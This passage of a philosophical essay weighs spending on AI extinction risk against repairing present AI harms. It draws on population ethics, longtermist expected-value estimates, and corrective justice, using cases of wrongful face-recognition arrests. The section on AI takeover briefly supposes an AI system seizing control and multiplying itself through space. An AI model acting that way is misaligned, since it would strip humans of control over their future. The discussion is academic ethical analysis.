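Programme B's lead of 28 to 1 comes entirely from the 8 billion people alive today. The usual case for putting extinction first relies on the far larger number of people who will live later if humanity survives. Many philosophers doubt that these people could complain about never coming to exist. If those philosophers are right, preventing extinction loses most of the value longtermists see in it, but Programme B's lead stays the same.

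### Where the enormous numbers come from

Greaves and MacAskill estimate the size of the future by multiplying how many centuries civilisation might last by how many lives each century could support. Their Earthbound figure of 100 trillion (10^14) lives, for example, is 10,000 centuries times 10 billion lives per century. If humanity spreads across the Milky Way, the same multiplication gives 10^36 lives.

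Greaves and MacAskill then use the expected number of future people rather than the most likely number, so unlikely scenarios with huge populations dominate the result. Anyone who gives humanity a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the galaxy must put the expected number at 10^32 or more, whatever else they believe. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24, which they consider cautious. They also try 10^18 and, as their most restricted estimate, the 10^14 of the Earthbound scenario, which excludes space settlement and conscious software.

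The last step is to multiply each estimate by the change in risk. Their assumptions about AI imply that spending $1 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, so each dollar saves one life on the restricted estimate and 10 billion on the main one.

In the two-programme example, adding 100 trillion future people at 70 units each would raise B's lead from 28:1 to about 700,000:1. The people alive today would be about one in 12,500 of those at stake, so whether they were rich or poor, or even what happened to them, would hardly affect the result.

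### Making people happy and making happy people

The philosopher Jan Narveson's classic reply was that we are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. A couple who could have a happy child and decide against it haven't let anybody down, because no child exists to miss out. On the person-affecting view, which generalises this thought, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

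A well-known comparison by Parfit is hard to reconcile with the person-affecting view. As *High risk, low reward* recounts, he imagined one war that kills 99% of humanity and another that kills everyone, and he thought the second many times worse. With today's population, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill 80 million more, so on the person-affecting view the second is only about 1% worse.

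Neutrality about creating people cannot be complete, since almost everyone thinks it wrong to create a child whose whole life would be agony. The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no reason to create happy people just because they would be happy. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first putting these two judgements together in 1967. The asymmetry is hard to justify because if a bad life counts against creating someone, a good life ought to count in favour.

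Johann Frick, who argued for rescuing the trapped miner, compares having children to making promises in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (Frick 2020). If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but the fact that you would keep a promise is no reason to make it. Similarly, in his view, our reasons to give people good lives depend on those people existing. The requirement is therefore conditional. If you create someone, you must make sure their life goes well. Creating a miserable person violates this requirement, while creating a happy person and creating nobody both satisfy it.

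The analogy explains the asymmetry, but it may not persuade anyone who doubts it. A kept promise seems to matter mainly because breaking it would be wrong, whereas a happy life seems good for the person living it. *against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, find his account more plausible than earlier ones but still criticize it.

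In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel starts instead from what is good for the person created. On the view he explores, a miserable life is worse for someone than never existing, but a happy life isn't better for them than never existing. He models this on a similar asymmetry in the value of early death.

Alarmingly, the asymmetry can count in favour of extinction. Suppose one future life in a thousand is miserable. On the restricted estimate, Programme B preserves 100 million future lives in expectation, 100,000 of them miserable. If the happy lives count for nothing, only the 8,000 living people B saves weigh against those 100,000 miserable lives, and the fund should arguably pay to avoid B. Nebel addresses the related objection that his view makes having children unacceptable. A defender could say that happy lives can make up for miserable ones without being a reason to create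 anybody, or could refuse to add up the miserable lives. But anyone who relies on the asymmetry to put present harm first needs some answer to this problem, or they will end up welcoming extinction.

### What is wrong with extinction if nobody is missing

In 2017, the contractualist Elizabeth Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that contractualism admits only the last two. This fits the contractualist rule that people may object to a principle only for reasons of their own. Someone who never exists has no such reasons, and neither does civilisation, because it is not a person.

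On Finneron-Burns's view, it matters a great deal how humanity ends. If everyone freely chose to have no children and lived out a contented life, it is hard to see who could complain. An AI catastrophe that killed 8 billion people against their will would be close to the opposite extreme. Such a catastrophe, which is what people worried about AI fear, would be wrong on this view, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

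One reply is that contractualism itself does not rule out a claim to exist. Parfit suggested that causing someone to exist can benefit them even if never existing would not have been worse for them. A contractualist could perhaps accept this and let possible people object to principles under which they would never exist. But possible people would then seem to have the same objection to a couple's decision not to have a child.

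Another reply accepts that possible people have no claims but says the end of all art, science and culture would be bad even if no individual had a complaint about it. This explains why Parfit's second war seems so much worse than his first. It also gives B some extra weight, though nobody knows how much. That weight comes from the loss of one civilisation, so we needn't multiply it by 100 trillion.

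### People who would not otherwise have existed

The harder problem for person-affecting views concerns people whose existence depends on what we choose. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, and almost any large policy changes both. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* describes a carbon policy that is slightly worse for each of the 8 billion people alive now but gives far better lives to the trillions who live two centuries from now and later. Because the policy changes when people conceive, those trillions are different people from those who would have lived under business as usual. They are not better off than they would have been, because without the policy they would not have existed. On a person-affecting view, the policy therefore seems to be a small loss for 8 billion people and a gain for no one. Parfit named this the non-identity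 problem.

The person-affecting view, which counts only people who will exist anyway, should also worry those who put present AI harm first. They often say that discrimination built into today's systems will harm people for generations. But a reform that changes who gets which job, and so who moves to which town, soon changes who is born. Most people born in 2150 under the biased system would never have existed under the fair one, so on a strict person-affecting view the reform does nothing for them. Almost nobody born more than a few decades from now would exist both with and without the reform.

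Greaves and MacAskill distinguish "narrow" views, which must accept this result, from "wide" ones. A wide view pairs each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compares how well off the two are, even if they are different people. It supports the carbon policy but need not count a smaller population as worse. Frick seeks a position between the two, on which we have reason to make our successors' lives go well if we have successors. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, offers another joint explanation of what he calls "two of the most intractable puzzles in population ethics".

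So it may be possible to care how future people live without caring whether there are any. But every such view gives up the idea that a choice can be bad only if some particular person loses by it, which is what made Narveson's slogan attractive.

### No claims, weaker claims and claims that do not add up

People who say that future lives shouldn't swamp present ones may mean that possible people have no claims, that they have weaker claims than the living, or that they have full claims that we must not add together. These three positions imply very different things about the two-programme example. The table uses the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future people.

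| Position | What future people add to B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full claims, added up | 7 billion units | B leads by 700,000 to 1 |
| Claims a thousandth as strong, added up | 7 million units | B leads by about 730 to 1 |
| No claims | Nothing | B leads by 28 to 1 |
| Full claims, not added up | Nothing, because each claim is tiny | A wins |

Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that future people have weaker claims. He imagines a generation that knows climate change will devastate lives in two thousand years but spends its money on trivial comforts. A century later, somebody solves the problem, so nobody in the distant future is harmed. Floris thinks the first generation still wronged those people by ignoring them. He concludes that distant future people already have rights as "expected persons", people who are sufficiently likely to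 exist. He replies to the non-identity problem that we can wrong them without knowing who they will be.

Floris argues that future people have less stringent rights than living people, since being an expected person matters only because being an actual person does. He compares this to the chance to provide education, which is valuable only because providing education is. When equally weighty interests conflict, those of living people therefore take priority. But a grave interest of future people can still override a trivial interest of living people.

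The step from "derives its value from" to "is less valuable than" is questionable. A vaccine is valuable only because of the illnesses it prevents, but that doesn't mean we should save a patient today rather than vaccinate someone who will otherwise catch the same disease next year. Floris's example is also about how well future people will live. Extinction directly raises the further question of whether an expected person has a right to become an actual one.

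Giving weaker claims to people who may never exist makes little difference if we still add the claims up. Even if their claims are a thousandth as strong as ours, B is further ahead than it would be if only the living counted. Someone could instead discount by time, so that claims further in the future are weaker. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest discount of this kind would defeat their argument. But at 1% a year, an agonising illness 500 years from now would count less than 1% as much as the same illness today, and few moral philosophers accept that the date of an illness matters in this way.

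Only the last position is enough on its own to rank A first, and it does so because of Curran's arguments against aggregation, not because of anything special about people who don't yet exist. Denying that possible people have claims is a much more radical view of them, but it still ranks B above A.

### Priority for people alive now

A longtermist might accept that future people count fully and still want to reserve some resources for people in need today. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer argues that this is harder than it seems. Her "Far-Future Priority Objection" is that if each decision favours the far future, resources will gradually shift away from the people who most need them now, especially in poor countries. The overall pattern can amount to neglect even if no single decision does anyone much harm.

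She illustrates the pattern with a law that doesn't mention a minority but gradually diverts resources from it to a better-off group nearby. After ten years the minority is much worse off, and it seems reasonable to say the law has seriously harmed it. Longtermists often say that helping the far future must not involve serious harm in the near term, and this constraint looks like it could protect people today.

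Hupfer rejects the ban on serious harm because it is either too strong or too weak. If the ban is absolute, it forbids repeatedly putting the future first, and longtermism fails. If high enough stakes can override the ban, they always will, because trillions of future lives are always at stake. In the 2025 journal article behind her post, she examines several other principles that would sometimes put the present first, and rejects them too. Longtermists must therefore accept the neglect of present people or find a new principle. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, presents impossibility results that instead create problems for those who reject longtermism whatever the facts.

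The dilemma is convincing against anyone who counts everyone who may live in the future. But Hupfer's figures probably overstate how much would be diverted. She reports that $100 would save 300,000 lives if spent on asteroids, 200 million if spent on pandemics, and a trillion if spent on AI. These are Greaves and MacAskill's results for 10^24 future people, while Hupfer herself speaks of tens of trillions. On the restricted estimate of 100 trillion people, the figures fall to 0.00003, 0.02 and 100 lives, respectively. The figure for mosquito nets is 0.025, so only AI still takes priority over them.

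Greaves and MacAskill also limit their claim to the next dollar society spends. They aren't sure it would hold if the best long-term projects already received 10% of world income. As the easy work gets done, money should at some point go back to people in need today. On the restricted estimate, the returns to AI work would have to fall by a factor of 4,000 before that point.

### What remains if only living people count

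Greaves and MacAskill (2021) assume that the risk of AI catastrophe is 0.1% and that spending $1 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk. On these assumptions, if we set aside all future generations, preventing a death costs $12,500, compared with $4,000 using mosquito nets. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites a 2021 estimate of $5,000 from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

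| Chance of AI catastrophe this century | Expected deaths averted by $1 billion | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $1,250 |
| 5% | 4 million | $250 |

If nets save a life for every $5,000 spent, nets and AI work do equally well when the risk is 0.25%. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1% as a highly conservative figure and report that expert judgement tends to fall between 1% and 10%. Anyone who accepts even 1%, along with Greaves and MacAskill's guess about what $1 billion can achieve, should therefore prefer AI work to nets for the sake of living people alone.

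That guess is the weakest part of the estimate. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. If $1 billion averted 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, every cost in the table would rise tenfold, and nets would be more cost-effective at 1%. Nets also save mostly young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average victim of a catastrophe.

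The date of the catastrophe also matters. If it came in 2090, most of its victims would be people not yet born. The person-affecting view can count those who would have been born whatever we did, but a view that counts only people alive today excludes everyone not yet born. The figure of 8 billion therefore suits those who expect the catastrophe soon.

On these estimates, if the risk is 0.1%, Programme B's one-in-a-million cut would cost $100 million and save 8,000 people in expectation. The same money spent on nets, at $5,000 a life, would save 20,000. B beats A by 28 to 1 partly because A is an expensive way to help people. If we count only the living, take the risk to be 0.1% and add up benefits, the money should go to neither programme.

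### The case for governments

Governments don't usually choose between protecting their own citizens and fighting malaria abroad. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether preventing catastrophes would pass the ordinary cost-benefit test that American agencies apply to road safety and pollution. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.

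In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each at $7 million, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, gives $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount this by 7% a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to future generations and foreigners are ignored. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits exceed the costs by more than 20 to 1.

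At most $10 billion of the cost is for AI. On their cautious assumptions, that spending would pay for itself if it cut the risk over the decade by about 1 in 65,000, or by about 1 in 52,000 if only living Americans count.

Shulman and Thornley prefer the cost-benefit argument to the longtermist one partly because the longtermist one "overshoots". A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies that might rebuild civilisation, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley think voters would accept spending guided by cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk almost as much.

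This is a good argument that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it does not show that extinction risk should rank above present harm. The package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves, or $80,000 a life if we count 5 million expected survivors worldwide. A project passes the test when its benefits exceed its costs. Repairing faulty welfare software could easily pass too, in which case a government that followed the test would do both.

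### Whether the future is as long as the models assume

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully, but he disputes the arithmetic. He thinks one mistake is to treat a cut in this century's risk as if it secured the whole future. He takes an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which humanity could last a billion years on Earth and cutting extinction risk by 1 in 100 million is worth 100 million lives. But to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every one of 10 million centuries, which nobody alive today can ensure.

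A related mistake is to ignore other catastrophes. People saved from one may soon die in another, so preventing the first adds fewer years of life than it seems to. Thorstad reworks a well-known estimate of the cost of reducing the risk of biological catastrophe. In one of its models, the work costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If humanity also faces a 20% risk of extinction each century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the work lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $35,000 and $100,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. The third mistake Thorstad identifies is neglecting how populations change. Standard demographic models give a significant chance that the human population will fall well below a billion.

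*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model to show that the more dangerous we expect the world to remain, the less astronomical the value of saving it is. If each century is worth *v* and carries an extinction risk of *r*, the expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At a risk of 20%, that is only four times the value of one century. Removing a given fraction of this century's risk adds that same fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is.

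We can apply this model to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI. If every century carries a 20% risk and contains 10 billion lives, getting through the present one secures about 50 billion lives on average, rather than 100 trillion. Spending $1 billion to cut the risk by 1 in 100,000 then saves 500,000 lives, at $2,000 each. That is still cheaper than nets, but by a factor of two rather than 4,000, and only about six times better than the $12,500 we get by counting living people alone. So if the world will always be this dangerous, whether possible people have claims makes little difference to this estimate.

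The enormous estimates hold only if the danger passes. If humanity survives this century and the risk then drops to 1 in 10,000 per century, the expected future is 10,000 centuries long, which matches the restricted estimate. *High risk, low reward* calls this assumed drop in risk the "time of perils" hypothesis and argues that it lacks good support. Some of the people who fear AI most have a reason to believe it, because they expect that an advanced AI under human control could help remove the other dangers. The value of the far future depends on this forecast about technology at least as much as on anything in population ethics.

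### If AI takes over and others live on

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the long-term effects of AI matter even if it is no loss when possible people never exist. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, an AI takeover might not leave the Earth empty. A system that seized control might spread through space and create vast numbers of other AI systems to pursue its goals. If those systems were conscious, their lives would matter morally. A dictator might also use advanced AI to entrench his rule forever over a large human population. In either case there would be a huge population, and what we do now could affect how well it lives. On most views about population, it is good to improve the lives of a large population of roughly fixed size.

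This does not follow on narrow person-affecting views, because the beings who live after a takeover would be different individuals from those who would live without one. Greaves and MacAskill consider those views implausible for this reason, and the carbon policy suggests they are right. The reply is stronger against wide views. It is stronger still against the procreation asymmetry, because someone who sees no reason to create happy beings still has a strong reason to prevent the creation of trillions of miserable ones.

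But the reply supports spending money on a different goal from Programme B's, which is to lower the chance that all humans die. If the AI systems that replaced us lived splendidly, then on a wide view there might be nothing wrong with the later future, and the loss would again fall mainly on the 8 billion people they replaced. If they lived wretchedly, their suffering would be the main reason to prevent the takeover. The reply therefore supports work on what advanced AI systems will be like and who will control them, and it supports preventing extinction only where the two coincide. Many people who put present harm first also share the concern about permanent dictatorship, since they already worry about mass surveillance.

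Rejecting the enormous numbers only because people who are never born can't miss out doesn't answer this argument, since the beings in these scenarios would exist and could suffer. Someone could still reject the argument by refusing to add up tiny claims, because a small change in the odds of a takeover gives each of those beings only a tiny claim.

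## The duty to stop and repair ongoing injustice

Unlike the grounds examined so far, which compare what people stand to gain or lose, the duty to repair depends on who caused the loss. If you break a neighbour's window, you owe the neighbour a new pane, even though the money would do more good at a malaria charity. Someone who thinks of present AI harm this way can grant that Programme B does 28 times as much good as Programme A and still choose A, because they think the fund owes the money to A's beneficiaries.

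Corrective justice is the duty of those who wrong others to stop and to repair the damage. Kelly's *Redress and Reparations for Injurious Wrongs* discusses a theory of tort law on which an injurious wrong gives its victim a claim to redress, and extends the discussion to reparations for Black Americans. On that theory, victims are entitled to press their claims but don't have to. If you break your neighbour's window, they may tell you to give the money to charity instead of paying for the repair. A's beneficiaries could likewise release a debtor who wanted to fund B, but nobody else could do so for them.

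### Wrongful arrests after a face match

In July 2025 US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, over bank thefts in North Dakota, where she says she had never been. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* describes her lawsuit, which alleges that a Fargo detective got the arrest warrant with an uncorroborated face-recognition match from Clearview AI. Prosecutors dropped the charges that December. By then Lipps had spent more than five months in jail and had lost her home, her car and her belongings. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges, and that in March 2026 Fargo acknowledged investigative errors.

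If the allegations are true, Lipps has a claim against Fargo that people who are merely unlucky don't have. It is less clear what Clearview owes her. Her complaint says that vendors warn police not to rely on a match alone. These warnings shift blame towards the police, but they also show that the vendors foresee the misuse.

Responsibility often extends beyond one detective. In 2023, a casino's system in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger with a man it had banned for falling asleep on the premises. A sergeant told a rookie officer to arrest Killinger, and the officer did so even though Killinger's identity documents gave a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer took full responsibility when he testified in January 2026. Killinger's lawyer also blames the city for failing to train its officers.

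Police can arrest the wrong person even when face recognition makes a correct match. In Jacksonville, Florida, someone used online photographs of Nick, a supermarket manager, to impersonate him in messages to an undercover officer. Face recognition identified Nick from the photographs, and police arrested him without finding out who had sent them. According to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026), his family lost $45,000 in wages and legal fees. After a judge ordered the record expunged, the court clerk took more than a year to remove it from a public database.

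The duty also includes stopping the practice, and there is some reason to doubt that police forces will do so unprompted. ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) describes how police arrested Robert Dillon for a crime in a city he had never visited. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) says that the officer who swore the affidavit against Dillon was promoted a few months later. It also names the sheriff's office that maintains the face database. These are one side's claims in a pending case.

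In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a detective go ahead, treating reliance on an unchecked face recognition match as a possible constitutional violation. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, Osorio spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025, although he was at work in Nebraska when another man tried to cash a cheque in Kentucky. The detective's department already had a policy against making arrests based on a match without further investigation.

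In June 2026, Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported at least 15 known wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States. In September, Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put the number at 16 or more. The true number is probably higher, since a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union says that some police deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. But paying $1 million to each of the 16 would cost $16 million, which is only 0.16% of the $10 billion that Shulman and Thornley's package allows for AI, so repairing the documented wrongs would hardly delay work on extinction risk.

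### Harms without a single wrongdoer

Other present harms vary in how easily we can find somebody who owes repair. Automated benefit decisions are a fairly easy case, because a government usually runs the system. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used crude automated income averaging rather than AI in today's sense, accused hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients of debts they did not owe. The government ended the scheme, repaid the money and in September 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

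A man who uses an AI tool to turn a colleague's photograph into a sexual image without her consent wrongs her directly, and a company that could easily have blocked the request may share the responsibility. In January 2026, British and European regulators opened investigations into the social network X after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make such images. Because the users are often anonymous, the company may be the only party from which a victim can get redress.

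Data work is the hardest of these cases. In 2023 TIME magazine reported that Kenyan workers hired through a contractor to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. OpenAI and the contractor both made choices that affected these workers. But the wages also reflect local unemployment and how easily such work moves between countries, and a single company that paid more might lose the contract to another.

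Structural injustice is disadvantage caused by the normal working of institutions rather than by one wrongdoer. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed the idea in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011). Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat, buys a car to reach her job from a cheaper area, and then can't afford the deposit on a new home. Landlords, employers and officials may all have treated her decently and lawfully, yet she faces homelessness. Young thought everyone whose actions help reproduce such a structure shares a responsibility to change it, mostly by acting together. She did not think they were all guilty, and she thought they had considerable discretion over which injustices to work on.

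Young's account lets people choose which injustices to address, so it is a weak basis for putting present AI harm first. It gives an engineer a reason to help improve data workers' conditions, but she could also meet her responsibility by campaigning for better housing.

The two kinds of justice aren't always clearly distinct. Page (2022), in *Reparations for White Supremacy*, defends a "structural turn" in the debate about reparations to Black Americans, from slavery as a single episode to a long series of state-sponsored injustices. If that is right, an injustice can be structural and still have a wrongdoer. Most of the Americans whom police have wrongly identified using face recognition are Black, so a police department might owe more than compensation for one mistaken arrest.

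### Killing slowly

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her "Gender Shades" research on bias in face-analysis software, argues against ranking harms by how spectacular they are. In a passage of her 2023 book *Unmasking AI* that AIPressRoom reposted, she writes that the temptation to see physical violence as the ultimate harm makes it easy to forget structural violence. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung used that term for the way institutions and social structures keep people from meeting their basic needs. Buolamwini counts AI that denies people health care, housing or work as structural violence, and concludes that "AI systems can kill us slowly." She repeated the point in an interview carried by the radio station WFDD.

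This argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that present harm means hurt feelings and inconvenience. If software wrongly refuses a patient treatment and the patient dies, that death is as bad as a death in an AI catastrophe. But because the deaths are equally bad, the argument does not by itself rank present harm first. Expected-value calculations already count slow deaths, provided someone estimates how many there are. If Programme A spared each of its 1,000 beneficiaries an early death (a loss of 35 units) instead of a loss of 10 units, Programme B's lead would fall from 28:1 to 8:1.

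To go further, a defender of Buolamwini has to say that institutions are inflicting these deaths and must stop, whatever else the money could fund.

### What a count of well-being leaves out

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks that people who compare programmes by their effects on well-being cannot properly see this kind of wrong. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (Crary, 2023) extends to longtermism her earlier criticism of effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Effective altruists typically assess single interventions by their effects on well-being, and Crary argues that this neglects the structures that keep producing misery and weakens the political bodies that could challenge them.

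Crary objects to assessing everyone's well-being from a detached, universal standpoint, and not only to what such assessments leave out. When anti-racist, feminist and Indigenous movements protest against violence, they object to structural obstacles and the absence of reparations. According to Crary, we can't understand such wrongs without knowing the history and function of the social mechanisms that reproduce them. She argues that somebody who takes the detached standpoint will miss these wrongs, and may strengthen the social structures responsible by helping to hide what they do.

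Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer have replied, as Crary reports, that even if effective altruists have favoured easily measured interventions, nothing in principle stops them from evaluating social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. Crary answers that effective altruists' detached method undercuts this reply.

Her answer seems too strong as a claim about knowledge. A person can learn the history of policing in Florida, conclude that a ban on arrests based on face matches would do much good, and still compare the ban impartially with other uses of the money. Her answer is more plausible as a claim about what a total of well-being can express. If Lipps lost ten units of well-being through Fargo's fault and another woman lost ten through a flood, the two losses would count equally in the total, although only Lipps would have a claim to an apology and compensation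 from Fargo.

This shows that the total is incomplete, but Crary's argument gives no way to work out how much weight the missing part should get. Although she would probably see the request for a weight as another symptom of the method she rejects, a fund with one budget still has to choose what to support.

In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues draw a more practical conclusion from similar criticisms. They worry that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias look trivial, and they want "AI justice" to get attention as well as AI safety, which includes securing minimally good lives for people now and working with communities that AI has harmed. Someone could do all this and still spend a good deal on preventing extinction.

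### Money that the giver owes

The political theorist Chiara Cordelli offers a more direct argument about budgets. In *The Problem With Discretionary Philanthropy*, Cordelli (2016) argues that under present-day conditions rich donors may not choose their causes, although most people assume they may because the money is theirs. She writes that "debtors cannot be choosers": if the money in my pocket is rightfully yours, I may not decide whether to return it or give it to somebody else.

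Cordelli gives two reasons for thinking that the wealthy are debtors. First, when a government cuts public services, the well-off tend to gain because they pay less tax and can buy what they need privately, while the worst off lose things they have a right to. Those who benefit from this unjust system therefore owe reparative justice, which she defines as fair compensation for harm they can be held liable for. Second, citizens of democratic states can become liable for unjust policies carried out in their name, even if they gained nothing and didn't vote for them. This second argument could make poor citizens liable too, so the argument from benefit better explains why the wealthy in particular should pay.

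Donors who owe this debt should ignore what they personally care about and try to bring their fellow citizens as close as possible to where they would have been without the harm, up to a sufficient level. They should start with goods that can't wait, such as primary education and maternal care. Cordelli's later chapter *The Duties of Private Donors* describes the duty as transitional, because public institutions should eventually take it over. A commenter on her earlier piece objected that donors would give less if they lost their freedom to choose. Losing that freedom would be a poor excuse for not meeting a debt, but reduced giving is a real problem while no government enforces the duty.

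If Cordelli is right, the 28 to 1 comparison is irrelevant to a donor who owes the money to A's beneficiaries. A donor who chose B because it does more good, and not on a whim, would still be deciding how to use somebody else's money.

Cordelli's argument doesn't favour work on present AI harms in general, though. It implies that a rich American should fund American schools and maternity care before an audit of hiring software. It also seems to rank schools and maternity care above mosquito nets in Africa, because the debt is owed to fellow citizens. The sums involved could easily exceed what most donors have. The argument supports Programme A only if A's beneficiaries are among the people owed, which is plausible for people who lose welfare payments and less so for a foreign data worker.

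### Doing harm and allowing it

People usually owe repair because of something they did. Most people think it is worse to push somebody into a river than to walk past somebody who is drowning, even if the result is the same. Philosophers call this the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defines the constraint as the view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it.

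The constraint applies to each person's own conduct. Under it, I must not push anyone into the river, even if pushing one person would stop someone else from pushing five. A police force therefore has a special reason not to jail innocent people. A foundation that has jailed nobody does not have the same reason to stop the police, though it may have other good reasons.

Long-term consequences create a difficulty for the view that harms I cause weigh more than benefits I bring about. Even a drive to the shops delays other people slightly and so can change who is born. Over centuries, the trip will probably cause many deaths and prevent many others. On this view, the trip looks wrong, and so does almost everything else. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, conclude that the usual constraints on doing harm imply that we should try to do as little as possible in our lives.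 They suggest that the most promising way out is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to do good with a long-term focus, which would suit Programme B.

Unruh, who had also defended the distinction between doing and allowing harm in a 2020 thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, offers a less drastic solution. She proposes that when an action, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Nobody can say in advance that my trip to the shops worsens any particular person's prospects, so the constraint against doing harm doesn't rule it out.

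Her proposal preserves the constraint for most of the harms that critics of AI complain about. An officer who arrests people on an unchecked match clearly raises the risk that innocent people go to jail. Face recognition that made every resident safer on balance would be a harder case, because Unruh's view, like Frick's, would seem to give its victims no special protection. But since wrongful matches fall mainly on Black people, it could easily raise the risk for some residents while lowering it for most, and then the full constraint would apply. (A company whose systems raised everyone's risk of death would face it too, which suggests that extinction risk may itself be an injustice.)

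### How strong the duty is

People who invoke justice against spending on extinction risk seldom say how much weight it should have against other considerations. They might mean that the duty to repair injustice has absolute priority, that it has extra weight, or that it limits what an agent may do until the injustice is repaired.

In the two-programme example, absolute priority would require a fund that had wronged A's beneficiaries to choose A even if B cut extinction risk by 50 percentage points and saved 4 billion people in expectation. This is very hard to accept. Even ordinary debts can wait in an emergency. If I owe you £50 today and meet an injured stranger who needs a £50 taxi to hospital, I should pay for the taxi, explain myself and repay you later.

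If absolute priority applied to every injustice, it would also block almost all prevention. No society has ever finished repairing its wrongs, so a government that had to do so first could never build a flood barrier or vaccinate anyone. A defender can reply that each agent must only repair its own wrongs first. The priority is then much less demanding, since a city can compensate a few people it wrongfully arrested and still build the barrier. But it still fails in emergencies, and some agents, such as a state with a long history of injustice, might never finish repairing their wrongs.

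Thorstad lists reparative duties among the possible reasons for putting other things before the welfare of the far future. He warns that such reasons can't easily outweigh that welfare if we accept longtermists' usual figures. By one of these figures, early work to detect dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved in expectation. At that price, $100 saves about 700 lives, and few people would insist on first using it to settle a $100 debt. Thorstad advises questioning the figures as well.

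Extra weight is easier to defend, but it has to be very large. A needs a factor of 28 to match B, or 280 if B cuts the risk by one in 100,000. Punitive damages in American courts give a crude idea of what people consider reasonable. Courts sometimes add these damages, which Lipps is seeking, to compensation when the conduct was especially bad. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. If this meant that a wrongful loss counts about ten times as much as an accidental one, B would still lead by 2.8 to 1.

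Even ten seems high for an agent who had no part in the wrong. Suppose a kidnapper has locked one person in a cellar, and a landslide has trapped eleven people in similar cellars for just as long. A rescue team can free either the one or the eleven. I doubt many of us would tell the team to free the one person.

Treating justice as a limit on conduct may be the most convincing reading, and it demands less money. An agency that runs faulty welfare software has to stop cutting off people's benefits, even if it also funds research on advanced AI. Sometimes stopping costs little, as in Florence, Kentucky, where police only had to follow their existing policy. But if the agency could stop only by spending the whole budget on replacement software, the limit would require Programme A.

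The table compares these readings for two agents, on the assumption that only the wrongdoer must give repair special treatment.

| Strength of the duty | An agency that runs the faulty software | A foundation with no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute priority | Must fund A, whatever B would achieve | May fund B |
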